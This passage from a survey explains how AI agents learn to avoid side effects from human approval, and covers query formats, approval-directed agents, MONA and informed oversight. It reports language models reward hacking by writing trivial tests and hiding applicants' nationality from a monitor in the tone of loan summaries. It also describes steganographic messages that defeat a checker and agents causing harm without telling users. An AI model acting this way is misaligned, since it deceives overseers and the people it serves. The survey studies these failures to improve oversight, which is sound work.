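Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort it takes them. V(f) is the difference that remains between the feedback and the agent's predictions after the agent has learned from the latest answers in that format. The second term favours formats the agent has rarely used. In it, t is the number of rounds so far, n(f) is the number of times the person has answered in that format, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

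Suppose the agent has used approval and corrections equally often. A request for approval has a 90% chance of an answer, an effort of 1 and a remaining difference of 0.3, so the first term is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. A request for a correction has a 60% chance of an answer, an effort of 3 and a remaining difference of 0.05, so the first term is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4. The agent therefore asks for a correction, even though it takes the person more effort and is less likely to get an answer.

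Anand and Saisubramanian also tested each format on its own. Approval again needed more answers than corrections, and asking people to also rate the severity of each rejected action made little difference. Combining approval with corrections improved the results considerably. The best order of formats varied between settings, which is a good reason to let the agent choose the format as it learns.

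In simulations, the adaptive method reduced side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. But it used no slack. The agent added the learned penalties to its task costs with equal weight, so nothing capped the loss on the task. In a navigation setting where some harm was unavoidable, the average task cost was 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects, 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties in advance, and 64.8 for the adaptive agent, 79% more than the first. Anand and colleagues write that their method avoids side effects without substantially affecting the task, which is hard to reconcile with this result. A slack of 15% would have limited the cost to about 41.5, presumably with more side effects.

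The test with people is more informative, since it replaced the simulated approver. Thirty participants taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting other objects on the table. They could approve or reject a simulated action, pick the safer of two actions, or move the arm themselves to correct it or to demonstrate a safe move. Each participant tried four versions of the system:

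| How the agent chose its questions | Average penalty afterwards | Perceived workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| An earlier method that models how reliably people answer | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing the states well and using more than one format each made a large difference. The evidence that the adaptive method is better than the earlier one is weak, because the difference (1.17) is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive method's result (1.21). Approval was the least work for participants of any format, at 2.11 compared with 2.62 for demonstrations. This was the only significant difference between any two formats.

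The researchers, not the participants, decided which collisions counted as mild or severe. After an earlier trial, they also added example runs that showed safe and harmful behaviour. The study therefore shows that people can teach a robot a standard they have been given, but not whether the robot would learn what each person minds or what it would do if people disagreed. Anand and colleagues assume that every answer is accurate and leave biased feedback for later work.

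### Asking what a plan may change

An agent can also ask about features of its surroundings instead of its own actions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot classifies each feature as free (it may change it), locked (it may not) or unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

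The user's answer is therefore a veto. Zhang's robot will never dirty a locked carpet, and it doesn't do the task if no acceptable plan exists. Saisubramanian's agent, however, will dirty a rug it was told to avoid if every alternative exceeds the slack. Zhang's robot must also be able to predict every feature its plan will change, whereas Saisubramanian's agent starts without knowing that its actions have side effects.

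The robot doesn't need to ask about any feature that no sensible plan would change, whatever the user's answers. If it may ask about only k of the rest, it picks the set with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked about a different set. Suppose the robot can ask one question and knows a roundabout route that changes nothing but loses 20 points. Crossing the carpet would lose 10 points, and going through the door would lose 16. If the robot asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet, so the robot takes the roundabout route and loses 20 − 10 = 10 points more than it had to. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door. The extra loss is then only 20 − 16 = 4 points, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

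Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was much faster than checking every possible question. Its advantage over a simpler rule was largest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets.

Sometimes the robot knows no acceptable plan at the outset. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let it ask about one feature at a time until it finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists. In one example, there are two routes to the switch. Both change feature A, one also changes B, and the other also changes C. The robot thinks A has a 50% chance of being free, and B and C 60% each. An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be acceptable and start with the feature on it that is most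 likely to be free, which means asking about B or C. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about A first takes only 1.7, because if A is locked, both routes are ruled out and the robot can stop:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

Questions about features suit the bucket problem because the robot can ask whether it may spill a particular bucket, and the widow can refuse without explaining why or assigning the spill a numerical penalty. But the method assumes that she and the robot divide the world into the same features, and that the robot can't infer anything about one feature from her answer about another. So when she lets it empty one ordinary bucket, it learns nothing about the next, whereas a learned penalty would carry over.

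A yes or no can also leave out an important condition. Someone may not mind a robot opening a door, as long as it closes the door again. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a category for changes the robot must undo, which allows more precise answers but gives the robot more possible questions to consider.

### Letting people choose among plans

People can also judge whole plans. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) list this option in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, alongside approving actions and answering questions about features. The system generates a varied set of plans, and a person picks the best. Klassen and colleagues trace this approach to 2012 work by Nguyen and colleagues on planning for people whose preferences are unknown or only partly known.

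In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck driving to a factory leaves oil on every patch of ground it touches, and animals can no longer visit those patches. Approving the truck's moves one at a time would be difficult, because one oily patch may matter little while an unbroken line of them cuts a habitat in half. Someone looking at the whole route can see this, but only if they recognise the consequences from the plan. If every plan on offer divides the habitat, picking the best one doesn't make it acceptable.

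The agent also can't generalise much from a single choice. Someone who picks a longer route for the truck may be protecting the animals, or may just dislike oil near the road. The agent would need more choices or an explanation to tell which.

But a choice among plans can settle how much extra cost is acceptable to avoid side effects, which approval of single actions leaves open. If the delivery robot offers its owner all three routes, nobody has to set a slack for that trip, because the owner makes the tradeoff by choosing a route. An owner who picks the edge of the flower bed has decided that avoiding most of the damage is worth 3 extra points of cost, and that avoiding the rest is not worth another 4.

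## Choosing each action by the approval it would receive

The delivery robot could predict which route its owner would rate most highly, instead of asking the owner to choose one. In 2014, Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could make every decision this way. He calls such an agent approval-directed. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the idea with a person named Hugh and an agent named Arthur.

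### Hugh's ratings in place of a penalty

Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur can ask questions in plain English to a system that answers with probabilities. For each option, Arthur asks what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

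Suppose Arthur has to move the box across the room with the vase in the way. Hugh would rate the detour 0.9, standing still 0.4 and the straight path 0.2, because he can see that the straight path breaks the vase, so Arthur takes the detour. There is no impact penalty, so nobody has to choose a weight λ or a baseline. Nobody has to set a slack either, because Hugh weighs the delay against the vase when he rates the two routes.

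Choosing actions by predicted approval protects the late husband's bathwater and gives Arthur nothing to gain by breaking the vase while Hugh is out, as does Christiano's proposal to predict objections. But unlike an objection, a rating can also count in favour of a plan. Hugh would rate deflecting an asteroid very highly, although AUP forbids it.

The drawback is that only Hugh's approval protects against side effects, since Arthur has no separate penalty for them. If Hugh doesn't foresee that the straight path breaks the vase, he will prefer that path because it is quicker, and Arthur will take it.

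Christiano accepts that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But Hugh can be a much better judge than he would be in person, because he doesn't actually rate anything and Arthur can predict what he would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh's predicted ratings could also guide small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Billions of these decisions, each carefully considered, could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. An approval-directed agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

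The way Hugh assigns ratings also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and going around 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests two remedies, and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can withhold a high rating for crossing unless Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make his ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, going around has to get more than 0.99 for Arthur to choose it, even when the bridge would have held. Ratings that don't reflect severity can lead Arthur to risk other rare but disastrous side effects in the same way.

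Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently than agents with the wrong goal. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, does sloppy work but has no reason to fight him. This argument is fairly convincing for a careless overseer, but less so if Arthur becomes good enough at predicting ratings to find actions that Hugh would rate highly by mistake.

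Christiano's own doubts are mostly about whether anyone can build such an agent. Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggests letting Hugh's approval govern Arthur's internal decisions too, down to the level where a program executes its next instruction. He originally thought that a blind search over possible agents, judged only by their behaviour, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one, but later decided that it probably could.

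An early learning system called TAMER worked in much the same way. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed it in the late 2000s, and had people watch an agent play Tetris and signal whether they liked its moves. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. It didn't add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assumed that people already consider later consequences when they judge a move. In 2012, they found another reason to ignore future signals. People give more praise than criticism, so an agent that adds up all its future praise may keep repeating the same actions to collect more of it instead of finishing the task.

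### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Most reinforcement learning does add up future rewards. At each step, it favours the action a that maximises

r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(the step after) + …

where γ is the discount factor. Training therefore credits an action with whatever it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Myopic optimisation credits an action only with its own immediate reward, so the agent learns to maximise

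r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns points for the dirt it vacuums up, and has one step to prepare before it starts. It can wait, empty its dust bag or tip over a plant pot. None of these collects any dirt at once:

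| First step | Dirt collected now | Owner's approval | Dirt collected next | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | MONA score for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty the bag | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tip over the pot | 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the robot to tip over the pot, because the extra dirt outweighs the owner's disapproval. Under MONA, the robot empties the bag. The owner doesn't need to work out why a robot would tip over a plant pot, as long as doing so looks worse than emptying the bag. Approval also gives the robot a reason to prepare, because without it all three first steps would score zero.

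Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and the current rewards, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. They trace which variables lie on a path from the agent's decision to something it gets credit for. The current approval is one of those variables, so a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead whoever is rating it now.

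Companies already do something close to this when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies. Such a chatbot may flatter its users. MONA can't prevent this because the chatbot is rewarded for the flattery in the same step.

### What the MONA experiments tested

The experiments study multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two steps to score well by unintended means. Farquhar and colleagues built three simplified settings in which ordinary reinforcement learning would produce this behaviour. In each setting, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited earlier actions for a reward.

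In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The code earned a reward based on the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They also told the model it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

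After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used a list already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. The agent later settled on code that always returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

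Daniel Filan questioned this result when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, on AXRP. If the tests are scored only for correctness, ten copies of an easy test would get full marks. Full marks are worth 0.1, because the test score counts for a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose the agent's code would pass 80% of a careful set of tests and all of the copies. Leaving aside code length, the total is 0.9 with the careful tests and 1.1 with the copies, so ordinary training favours the copies. Under MONA, both sets of tests are worth 0.1 at the first step, so training doesn't favour the careful ones.

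Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave more comprehensive ones higher scores, even though nobody had told it to. He thought this made it a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. His team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, but he expected the agent would still avoid trivial tests by default, since training would not push it towards them. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the easiest to write.

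The same model scored the tests in both conditions, so the model alone can't explain the difference between them. Filan's point still limits what the result shows. MONA stops later rewards from favouring a bad first step, but either the overseer's rating or the agent's habits must still favour a good one.

In the second setting, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers designed the data so that the right answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. The applicant's income and expenses indicated the right answer only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

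The ordinary agent scored higher than that, but an AI monitor that checked its summaries for nationality found almost nothing. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary presented her finances favourably, and when it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little left over. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but had no real effect on the MONA agent's, which was about as high as it could be without using nationality.

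In one run, the researchers also accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. The monitor's penalty therefore probably did not cause the agent to hide it.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The researchers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

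*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the original team released. After ordinary training, a neural network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, and did what the researchers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned blocking it. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

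The approval in this setting was unusually good, however, because the researchers calculated it from a strategy that already solved the game in the intended way. It therefore favored the right move in every position. When they added random errors, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task reliably. Looking further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, there was a range of steps the agent could look ahead and get good results.

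### Forecasts, outcomes and learned overseers

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action before seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by giving each summary to a copy of the model that no longer learned and using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy to the right answer, and nationality affected the decisions again.

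Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to fall as overseers rely more on outcomes when judging actions. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts whether the action will be useful to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main experiments.

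Asking a better forecaster is riskier because traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent would earn it by cheating. Finishing the task in a simulator is riskier still. If the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and rewards the agent for the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

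Christiano's Hugh may fall on the wrong side of this line, since the resources Christiano would give him include hindsight. Hindsight makes his ratings more accurate, and he would be sure to notice a broken vase. But it also lets Arthur earn approval through a chain of events that nobody could have endorsed in advance.

Real overseers don't have perfect strategies to consult, so Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers. One predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the trick. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

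This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the trick back.

### What this means for side effects

None of these experiments measured side effects, and none of the approval came from a person. The blocked camera comes closest to a side effect, because the agent causes it and its designers don't want it. But the researchers counted it only as part of a way to score twice. They did not test whether the agent would avoid breaking something that didn't affect its reward.

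The results are most relevant to damage that an agent does to collect a reward later, as with the plant pot. If the overseer sees no good reason for the damage, MONA gives the agent no credit for that later reward. But when an agent breaks a vase on its way across a room, the damage and the benefit come in the same step, so only the overseer's rating can make the agent go around the vase.

MONA also doesn't solve the problem of Klassen's robot truck, whose oily patches may each look acceptable to an overseer who judges one move at a time. The truck doesn't leave the patches to gain something later, so shortening its planning horizon doesn't help.

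MONA can remove a protection that ordinary training provides. Suppose a robot fills a bucket and leaves the tap running. The floor floods one step later, and the designers have set a penalty for floods. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts this penalty against the earlier choice to leave the tap on, so the robot learns to turn it off. Under MONA, the penalty comes too late to count against that choice, so the robot learns to turn off the tap only if the overseer foresees the flood. MONA therefore suits damage that people would foresee but might not penalise heavily enough, and works less well for delayed damage that people can measure when it happens but don't see coming.

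### What the agent gives up

An agent that takes only actions whose purpose its overseer can see will miss good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly, so MONA would probably not have trained an agent to play it.

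How well MONA performs depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect forecasts, MONA finds the best possible strategy. They also show that if a skilled person's approval accurately reflects how well that person would do from each position, an agent that maximises this approval along with its immediate reward does at least as well as the person. At each step, the agent may find a better move than the person would have made, but it judges that move by how well the person could carry on from there. MONA could therefore do better than imitation, and could still produce superhuman agents. The proofs don't cover the mistakes that real approval will contain.

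In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the rewards. They expected this to become harder with more capable systems, since an agent trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it. They thought MONA might be worth its drawbacks earlier if developers couldn't tolerate even rare failures that looked like good behaviour.

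Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. In the programming setting, an agent could in one step write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA doesn't prevent this. Lindner said that this sometimes happened and that the penalty for long code helped to stop it. He argued that single-step tricks are easier to catch than multi-step ones because they give an agent less room to mislead people.

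This is plausible when the steps are small, but a single step can be very large. If one action launches a program that reorganises a company's files, the overseer has to foresee every important consequence when rating that action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want each step to be much smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

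Developers can also give the agent a slightly longer horizon, such as the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this generally improved performance but also led the agent to block the camera more often. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started cheating. But developers won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes. Even a very short horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid tricks, because it may take the first step of one for some other reason and then discover that the trick increases its reward.

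Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2020. An overseer rates an action by imagining what will follow, and can be wrong. In his example, as Filan retold it on AXRP, an AI system is writing a book that will turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves. Even a myopic agent is then rewarded for starting a long and harmful plan. Lindner had already granted in the interview that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad strategy look good, but he expected the strategies agents find by default to look worse to people than a sensible plan. The MONA experiments are consistent with his expectation, although they used a fairly weak language model and a toy game.

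### An overseer inside the agent

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn and reason like the human brain, defended approval-directed agents in 2026. He thinks the original idea may be worth saving, but he rejects the training methods that Christiano later built around it, because he doesn't think they could produce very powerful AI.

His argument starts from a comparison by Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of its utility function can rewrite the function to raise that output. If the agent instead judges plans by its current function, rewriting it looks like a bad plan. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a person's rating may try to manipulate that person. If it instead judges plans by what the person's current self would think of them, manipulation looks bad too.

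Byrnes describes two obstacles. A capable agent would consider far too many plans for a real person to judge, so it needs a learned substitute, whose judgments may come to differ from the person's. The substitute may also know too little to judge some plans. If an agent is inventing advanced nanotechnology, for example, the substitute can't evaluate plans that use concepts the person has never heard of.

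He then points to people who seem to work this way already. For example, Alex takes pride in being honest and admires someone who values honesty. Alex could win that person's praise with a clever lie, but the thought of lying immediately feels unpleasant because Alex imagines what the person would think of it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the brain, which he calls Approval Reward. If he is right, an intelligent mind can judge its plans by imagined approval, and an AI system might do something similar. A robot built on this principle would avoid breaking the vase in an empty house because it would imagine the owner objecting.

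One commenter asked how such imagined approval could stay accurate, since nothing corrects it if it drifts away from what is good. Someone can take pride in honesty but be mistaken about what it requires, and similarly, the robot's imagined owner might not mind about the vase. The commenter also doubted that people are a reassuring example, because they may behave well partly due to their limited intelligence, and developers would remove that limit from an AI system.

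Byrnes replied that he was interested in what brains can do, and was not proposing a plan for building safe AI. For his point, he thought it was enough that some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out. He agreed that using people as proof that safe AI is possible needs heavy qualification, but thought that some version of the argument holds, because at least some people make the world better. His example makes approval-directed agents more plausible as a kind of mind, but it doesn't explain how to give such an agent an imagined overseer that matches the real one.

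## What an overseer must know to judge side effects

An imagined overseer that exactly matched the real one would share its blind spots. Some agents learn to mislead the people who rate them, but even an agent that misleads no one can do harm with full approval if the overseer doesn't know enough to object.

### Actions that are easier to commit than to detect

An overseer who is smarter than the agent can still fail to judge its work. Taylor and colleagues imagine people training a system to write original novels. Even a system much less intelligent than its readers could copy an existing novel, using a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. Anyone who compared the two books side by side would easily see the copying, but the reader doesn't know which book to compare and might have to check a whole library.

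In another example, one system draws pictures of cats, and a second checks that the pictures carry no hidden messages to a third. The lowest-order bits of a digital picture have almost no visible effect, and in a picture with no message they would be random. The first system can use those bits to store an encrypted message that only the third can read. Encrypted text also looks random, so the checker, however intelligent, can't tell whether a picture contains a message.

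Side effects can also be hard to detect. Suppose a widow keeps a bucket of her late husband's bathwater. A robot spills it and refills the bucket from the tap, because its designers taught it to tidy up after itself. The widow sees a full bucket and approves. The robot didn't hide the spill on purpose, but it learns from her approval that spilling and refilling is acceptable.

Paul Christiano suggested training an agent to submit a report with each action, to help the overseer evaluate it. The novel-writing system could list the works its story copies or refers to, so that the reader has a few books to check instead of a library. The agent would then try to maximise

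rating of the action + informativeness of the report

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that rewarding a system for both its work and its explanation can create a conflict, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating of the work. Suppose a reader gives a copied novel 9 points if they don't recognise it and 2 if they do, and gives an original novel 6. If an informative report adds 2 points, copying without reporting it scores 9, copying and reporting it scores 4, and writing an original novel with an honest report scores 8. The system therefore copies a novel and doesn't report it.

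Raising the bonus to 4 doesn't fix this if the reader can't detect copying. The original novel then scores 10, but its honest report may be an empty list, which such a reader can't distinguish from an empty list for a copied novel. Both novels earn the bonus, so the copied one again scores higher, 13 to 10.

Nobody knows what the report must contain, either. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a format designed to reveal both could miss an offence nobody had considered. In the bucket example, the report would have to mention where the water came from, which looks irrelevant to anyone who doesn't know about the widow's husband. A report of everything the robot knows would include that fact, but the widow would have to find it. Taylor and colleagues leave open what range of reports would be wide enough and how to train a system to act well and report well at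 the same time.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead tries to deter plagiarism even when detection is unlikely. If a check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the copied book, and copying gains 3 points, a penalty of more than 3,000 points makes copying lose points on average. This could work for a planner that knows the rule, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to copy a thousand novels, on average, to receive the penalty once. The penalty also stops deterring copying if the check wrongly flags original novels just as often.

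Training on approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research, setting aside the possibility that the systems are deliberately sabotaging that research.

Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training eliminates exactly the 50 mistakes they catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers would catch only about 9 of these. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch 18% of them instead of 50%, so their review provides much less protection than before.

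Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Their example is a research agent that gives a test file a name revealing its purpose to the AI model being tested. A household robot's actions could have similarly unfamiliar side effects, and its owner would have no reason to ask about them.

### How well people check an agent's work

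Many agents show users a record of their steps so that people can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested such records in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display, which mixed the steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display reduced the time participants spent finding errors.

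*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which combines users' own accounts of failures with a user study, also concludes that showing people the record isn't enough, because they have to either read it themselves or rely on the agent's summary, which may be inaccurate. Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than those who only thought it plausible. These ratings may overstate how noticeable the failures are, because someone who had missed such a failure would think they had never experienced one. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not notice it while it was happening.

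Explanations seem to help. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people judged plans more accurately when the language model that wrote them also explained them, although their trust in the planner hardly changed. Letting the model refine its plan could increase trust even though its planning ability was the same. Accuracy is what matters for an approval signal, since more trust without more accuracy would just lead people to approve more bad plans. Similarly, participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as everyday assistants, may have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing.

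These studies of plans mostly concern mistakes in the task itself. Someone checking a travel booking knows which dates and destination to look for, but often doesn't know which side effects to look for. People may therefore do worse at judging side effects than these results suggest.

*SEAM* (2026) shows how much can depend on one fact. It tested agents that operate a computer on requests whose harm was apparent only from something on the screen. When the decisive fact was in an email that the agents didn't need to open, they opened it in 0% of runs in one setup and 6% in another, and caused the harm in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs respectively. A DeepSeek model that reasoned before acting opened the email in 48% of its runs. It caused the harm in 14% of those runs and 88% of the rest. The gap is large, though the model may also have been more careful in other ways in the runs where it opened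 the email.

The agents also often saw the decisive fact and went ahead anyway. Depending on the setup, they caused harm without telling the user in 14.5% to 76.7% of runs, and caused harm but told the user in at most 1.6%. After a harmful run, a user who relied on the agent's summary to approve the result would usually not have known that anything was wrong. Christiano's report would help only if training made agents include such facts, since these agents rarely disclosed them.

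### Harm that builds up over acceptable steps

An overseer can know everything about each step and still approve a harmful plan. Suppose a robot pushes a box across a rug of 20 squares and dirties every square it crosses. The owner doesn't much mind if up to a quarter of the rug gets dirty, but considers anything more a serious problem. The robot's route crosses six squares. If the owner is asked about each square separately, they approve each time because one square is only 5% of the rug. The six approvals together let the robot dirty 30% of the rug, which is over the owner's limit.

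No fixed penalty per square can match what the owner wants. If mild damage deserves a penalty of 1 and serious damage a penalty of 10, then the total penalty should be 1 for one dirty square, still 1 for five, and 10 for six. A penalty of 1 per square gives a total of 5 for five squares, which is too high, and 6 for six squares, which is too low. The oily patches that Klassen's robot truck leaves add up in a similar way.

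Such a side effect is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history of the agent's actions as well as its current state and action. The designers could add this history to the agent's description of the state, but recording which of 20 squares are dirty multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. A count of dirty squares would be enough for this rug, but the designers would have to know in advance that only the number mattered.

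*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns what to keep track of. The agent collects complete runs of its task, each labeled by its worst side effect as none, mild or severe. Typically, a person would judge each run as a whole and assign the label.

The agent then learns a finite state controller, a small machine that is always in one of a few internal states, called nodes. At each step, the controller receives a short description of what just happened, such as "drove fast through a puddle, with pedestrians nearby", and may move to another node. The nodes serve as a compressed memory of the run. When the run ends, the last node and the final description determine the predicted label. Nobody tells the agent which nodes a run should pass through, so the learning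 method alternates between estimating each run's path and adjusting the controller to make the observed labels more likely.

Finally, the agent plans over every combination of its ordinary state and the controller's node. It looks for the plan π with the highest task value V(π) that satisfies

V* − V(π) ≤ ζ, and expected number of side effects of type c ≤ α(c) for every type c

V* is the best possible task value, ζ is the slack, and α(c) is how much of each type of side effect the user will tolerate. The expected number of side effects gives less weight to later ones. Side effects have their own limit, unlike in Saisubramanian's earlier method, so the agent has no plan if none satisfies both conditions.

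Srivastava and colleagues tested this in versions of the earlier box-pushing and driving settings. In the box-pushing setting, dirtying up to 25% of the rug was mild and anything more was severe. After learning from 75 labelled runs, an eight-node controller correctly labelled 91.4% of 305 new runs, compared with 67% for a four-node controller. In the driving setting, splashing pedestrians was always severe, while driving fast through other puddles counted as mild only if it made up more than a quarter of the route. A seven-node controller trained on 300 runs was 89.3% accurate.

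An agent that ignored side effects caused severe ones in 95% of box-pushing runs and every driving run. The earlier method, which learned from approval of single actions, barely improved on this, causing them in 94% to 95% of box-pushing runs and 94% to 99% of driving runs. The new method caused no severe side effects, but it found no acceptable box-pushing plan until the slack reached 20%.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of judging whole runs, because the earlier method also enforces its slack separately at every step. In one small test with a total slack of 5, it could lose only 0.05 per step, but wrapping the box in a protective sheet meant losing 5 in one step. The method therefore never wrapped the box, even when it knew every penalty and the side effect depended on a single action. The accuracy of the controllers is better evidence that an agent can learn from verdicts on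 whole runs.

Such verdicts also have drawbacks. The owner has to see the whole run, either in a simulator or in real life, after the rug is dirty, and a label of "severe" doesn't identify the step that did the damage. The designers must also supply the vocabulary for the short descriptions, so someone has to know beforehand that puddles, pedestrians and speed might matter. Srivastava and colleagues leave the problem of errors in the data to future work.

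A run also ends when the task does. If the robot dirties one square of the rug a day, each run does little damage, but after six days the rug has the same damage as in the original example. The owner would have to judge the whole week's damage together, or the combined damage from all the robots if several share the house.

### When the same action gets different verdicts

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that a person's verdict on an action depends partly on how the agent usually behaves. A learned penalty treats that verdict as a fact about the action alone.

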